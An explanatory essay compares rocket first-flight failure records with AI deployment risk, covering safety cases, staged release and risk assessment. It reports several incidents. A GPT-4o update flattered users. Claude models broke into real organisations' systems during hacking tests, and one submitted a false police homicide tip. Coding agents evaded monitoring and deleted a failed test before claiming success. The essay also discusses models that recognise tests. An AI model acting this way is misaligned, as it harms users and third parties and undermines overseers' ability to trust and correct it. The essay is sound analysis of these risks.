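Estimates of the first factor, the chance of failure, also vary more for AI than the rocket figures suggest. Yudkowsky would put it close to 1 on the present course, while someone who expects developers to learn nearly everything from weaker systems might put it at 0.01. With that range, the first factor matters about as much as the second, and the rocket record cannot settle who is right.

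The acceptable failure rate also depends on whether people could recover from a failure. If 90% of failures were irreversible, keeping the risk of permanent catastrophe below 1% would require a first-attempt failure rate of no more than about 1.1%. About 5.5% of all orbital launches fail, including those of mature rockets. If only 1% of failures were irreversible, even new entrants' 73% failure rate would meet that target.

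The risk of an irreversible failure grows with the number of tries. If each try has a 45% chance of failing and each failure has a 10% chance of being irreversible, the risk is 4.5% for one try and 37% for ten independent tries. If developers learned from each try as quickly as in the power-law model for rockets, with β at 0.45, the ten-try risk would fall to about 22%. Much of that risk would come in the first few tries, before learning had taken effect.

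"Failure" also means different things in the two fields. Most failed launches hurt nobody. An AI system could fail at its task and be merely useless, or do its task well and still be dangerous. The share of AI failures that could lead to catastrophe might be small, which is another reason not to read the table as a forecast.

### Differences between rockets and AI systems

A capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A rocket cannot do this. Engineers can put a dummy of the right mass in a capsule, and the capsule will fly as it would with an astronaut on board. Kokotajlo, commenting on *Irretrievability*, calls this a huge difference between AI and almost every other field of engineering. A capable AI system might also resist correction, unlike a rocket.

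Rocket engineers also know the physical laws that govern their machines and can usually trace a failure to a particular part. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand what happens inside their systems far less well than NASA understood conditions in space. For both reasons, the record of first rocket flights could make advanced AI look safer than it is.

Other differences favour AI. Developers can copy a system, run it millions of times, examine the results, and stop it without losing anything. They can also give it more responsibility in small steps. Rocket engineers can rarely do any of this with a complete rocket. Systems that do allow it, such as homebuilt aircraft, tend to do well on their first attempts.

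A million test runs without a failure would imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3 in a million, but only if the tests resemble real use. NASA test-fired the Saturn V's J-2 engine 1,700 times without discovering that a fuel line would break within 100 seconds in a vacuum. For an AI system, the condition missing from tests could be a real opportunity to take control, which developers cannot safely provide.

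Some critics also think the comparison makes AI look too fragile. In one version of the comparison, a rocket will miss the Moon without a specific plan to hit it, because the Moon fills only a small part of the sky. A commenter objected that AI systems and their values tolerate errors much better than rockets do. A cracked nut destroyed the first Falcon 1, whereas a neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, often works almost as well after engineers delete many of its connections.

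This tolerance is real, but it concerns how well a network performs. A system that keeps working despite small errors could also keep working towards a slightly wrong goal. One of the main disagreements between Yudkowsky and his critics is whether that would be harmless or disastrous in a very powerful system.

Kokotajlo suggests two ways to reduce the danger, one for each factor in the table. Realistic tests that a system cannot distinguish from real use would make the critical try less of a first attempt, and so less likely to fail. Monitoring and several independent safeguards would make a failure less likely to be permanent.

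## The record of AI systems when first released

The nearest AI equivalent of a first flight is the first time a new model does real work for people outside the team that trained it. Developers have described several cases in which a model at this stage did something their tests had missed. These accounts resemble investigations of lost rockets, except that the developer usually writes them itself. They explain fairly well how faults get past testing, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

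### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests could block a release, but they mainly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Expert testers talked to the model, and a small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The automated results looked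 good and the users in the A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model sycophantic. Ariane 5's parts also failed in combination. One of OpenAI's changes rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new reward weakened the effect of an existing one that had limited sycophancy.

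The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching this fault, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to get those ratings will tend to score well on them.

OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its expert testers. That may be right, but testers' vague sense that something is off is useful only if they don't feel the same way about most good updates, and OpenAI gives no figures on that. Its other changes are easier to defend. It added tests for sycophancy, decided that behaviour problems could block a release, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases.

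### Break-ins during security tests

Users noticed the GPT-4o problem because it appeared in their own conversations. Faults in work that users don't see can take much longer to find. The most serious failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during tests of its models' hacking skills.

In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened during tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

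The false instructions partly excuse the models' behaviour, since a model told that its target is simulated has less reason to hold back. Anthropic tested this by editing one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, acknowledged that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway. Anthropic still considers the misbehaviour narrow, because the models kept to the exercises they were given, never hid their actions, and in some cases tried to stop. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

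Anthropic took months to find the incidents. The earliest of the first three it found dated from April 2026, but it did not begin reviewing its transcripts until 23 July, the day it stopped all its hacking tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that group in August while gathering material for outside reviewers, and found a fourth break-in, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, using software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and Claude to review those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

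That result is reassuring, although Anthropic used one of its own models to check its models for misbehaviour. The company also built a system that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

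### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described further cases. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than the break-ins.

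Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip while inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote in a police form that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

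On 18 July, Anthropic's model Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip had gone to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

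The table compares how long the developers took to notice each problem.

| Problem | Began | Developer noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days |
| Earliest of the first three break-ins | April 2026 | 23 July 2026 | About 3 months |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

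Controllers usually know within minutes that a rocket has failed, and the public learns soon after, but an AI developer can be unaware of a failure for months. Any current count of AI failures is therefore likely to be too low.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes an assessment of the risks from its models every three to six months. In February 2026, it rated the risk from misaligned models "very low". In August, it raised the rating to "low" because of the security incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The January break-in happened before the February rating, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

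On 20 October, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of the August assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

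The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. If the models were safe because of good alignment training, some of that safety might carry over to the next model. If they were safe because they couldn't do enough damage, the rating becomes less reassuring as capabilities improve. Jurkovic and colleagues' view therefore gives little reason to expect the first critical try to go well.

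The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk that AI could speed up AI research too much. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that they had not. Experts with access to much of the same evidence couldn't settle whether a warning level had been reached, which is much harder to determine than whether a rocket reached orbit.

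### Why AI has no comparable base rate

Calculating a base rate requires a unit to count, a definition of failure and a full list of cases. Rocket analysts disagree about the first two, but their choices usually change the failure rate by only a few percentage points. For AI, the choice of unit can change the rate by a factor of thousands or more.

| Unit | What counts as a failure | Failures | Rate |
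|---|---|---|---|
| Major GPT-4o update, May 2024 to May 2025 | Developer withdrew it | 1 of about 5 | 20% |
| Run of AISI's hacking exercise | Model took unsanctioned actions | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Coding session | Severe evasion of monitoring | About 170 of 8,600 | 2% |
| Transcript in Anthropic's first search | Break-in at a real organisation | 3 of 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcript in Anthropic's wider search | Break-in at a real organisation | 4 of 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

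The last two rows count nearly the same events. The rate falls by a factor of about 2,500 because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from models that had no internet access and so could not have broken into anything. Both denominators are valid, but neither rate measures the chance that a new model will do something dangerous when people first rely on it.

The coding sessions come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of real work by AI coding agents from the research organisation Transluce. The study also found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of sessions. In one example, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. These sessions are probably the closest equivalent to rocket flight records, because the agents were doing ordinary work and the total number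 of sessions is known. However, the study measured how often agents misbehave in a session, whereas a first-flight rate measures how often a new design fails the first time.

It's also unclear when an AI model's first flight happens. OpenAI had made about five major updates to GPT-4o under the same name. Anthropic's staff were "heavily" using an unreleased model called Model 2 by August 2026, so a serious failure could have come before any public release. Haiku 4.5 had been out for nine months when it sent the false tip. Rocket analysts also have to decide whether a modified version counts as new, but they can agree on when each one lifted off.

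Definitions of failure are no more settled. OpenAI withdrew a model because its manner was harmful, although it had passed its safety tests. Anthropic's instructions for Haiku 4.5 did not forbid the form, so someone could blame the instructions rather than the model for the tip. The break-ins might count as a model failure, a configuration error or both.

Incident databases help researchers find cases, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. Each entry has a short AI-written summary and a label that marks it as an incident, which has caused harm, or a hazard, which could. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the first three break-ins and attributes them to a malfunction caused by misconfigured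 test environments. Anthropic disclosed the fourth eight days after the date of that entry. A database built from news reports can't include incidents that developers haven't found or published, and it has no entries for releases that went well. McDowell's launch records can be used to calculate a failure rate because they also list successes.

Companies' own lists have similar gaps. OpenAI now publishes misalignment reports and notices on its alignment blog, and Anthropic has begun issuing separate reports between its scheduled ones. A company that looks more carefully for problems will appear to have a worse record than one that doesn't.

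No AI release has caused a global catastrophe. If there have been 200 major releases, and we treat them as independent, the 95% upper limit on the chance of catastrophe per release is about 1.5%. That limit applies to the next release only if it is much like the others. METR thought the risk from past models was low mainly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so their record is weak evidence about more capable models.

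### Safety cases

Without a base rate, developers can try to show that a particular AI system is safe by writing a safety case. This is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models in use in summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the argument was also meant to cover future models within a stated scope. Extending the argument to later models is a kind of flight credit, and it raises the same question of how similar the next system must be.

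Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The report gives four separate arguments for the third claim, and judges such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of each.

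Several moderately good arguments can together make a strong case if they are independent. Two of the four arguments are that earlier Anthropic models showed no sign of such misalignment and that the current models did well in an alignment assessment. If models behave better whenever they recognise a test, both arguments could be wrong for the same reason, much as both of Ariane 5's guidance units failed because of the same error. Anthropic lists, as one of the report's limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

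AI models recognise many of their tests. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, signals inside the model indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices. The figure for earlier models was 32% to 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic has given little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

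AI systems may behave better or worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in comparable real situations. The tests covered how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose for the test made them worse. The models seem to have failed partly because they misjudged the tests' purpose.

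This weakens the worry that models always behave better when watched, at least for these models and tests. But it doesn't make the tests good evidence, because a model that behaves differently once it guesses a test's purpose could also hide a fault when it guesses correctly. OpenAI has started to track the gap, which could eventually let it correct test results if the gap stays similar from one model to the next.

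Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, doubts that outsiders can check such arguments yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that others could verify or refute. She adds that training may teach models only to do well on alignment tests. The numbered claims in Anthropic's report partly answer this criticism, because a reviewer can dispute them one at a time. But Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

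### Staged release

A developer can also give a model to a few users first and expand access if nothing goes wrong. This works if a fault shows up in the early stages, someone notices it before the next stage, and the developer can undo the harm. A developer needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 1 in 10,000. A company the size of OpenAI can easily collect that many, but recognising the fault is harder. OpenAI ran a small trial of its GPT-4o update, but the method failed because the company lacked the right measurement and took the users' approval as a good sign.

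Staged release can also fail when faults take a long time to find. If a developer had expanded access every week, a fault that took 72 days to find would have gone undetected through ten expansions. Longer stages would help, but they would also reduce sales.

AI often does well on the third condition. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, though it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed. Anthropic could not undo a break-in by switching off the model, because the model had already reached someone else's systems. Staged release therefore protects better against faults in a model's answers than against faults in its actions.

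### Probabilistic risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for an AI system would combine the chance that the model misbehaves with the chances that each safeguard fails. Suppose a coding agent seriously evades monitoring in 2% of sessions, close to Transluce's figure. An automated monitor misses 10% of those cases, and a human reviewer misses 20% of what the monitor missed. The evasion then gets past both in 400 of every million sessions (0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.04%). If whatever deceives the monitor also deceives the reviewer, the reviewer catches none of the remaining cases and the number rises to 2,000.

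Multiplying the probabilities is the easy part of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A useful PRA needs a fairly complete list of ways to fail, and both sycophancy and the police form were missing from the lists that mattered. It also needs failure rates measured in conditions like real use. Transluce's sessions provide these for ordinary coding, but nobody has them for an attempt to take control. The rates must also stay roughly stable, although developers replace their models every few months. Shuttle analysts had similar trouble with risks they had not identified, but their vehicle flew for 30 years.

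AI developers could probably meet these conditions for everyday faults better than rocket engineers do, because they have millions of sessions to count. The probabilities of catastrophic faults would have to come largely from expert judgement. The 1 in 100,000 figure from NASA's managers shows how wrong such estimates can be when nobody outside can check them.

Outsiders have begun to check AI companies' systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's reviewers have since seen much more of Anthropic's private data, but the public hasn't. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anyone else who wanted to put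 probabilities into a PRA would have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.
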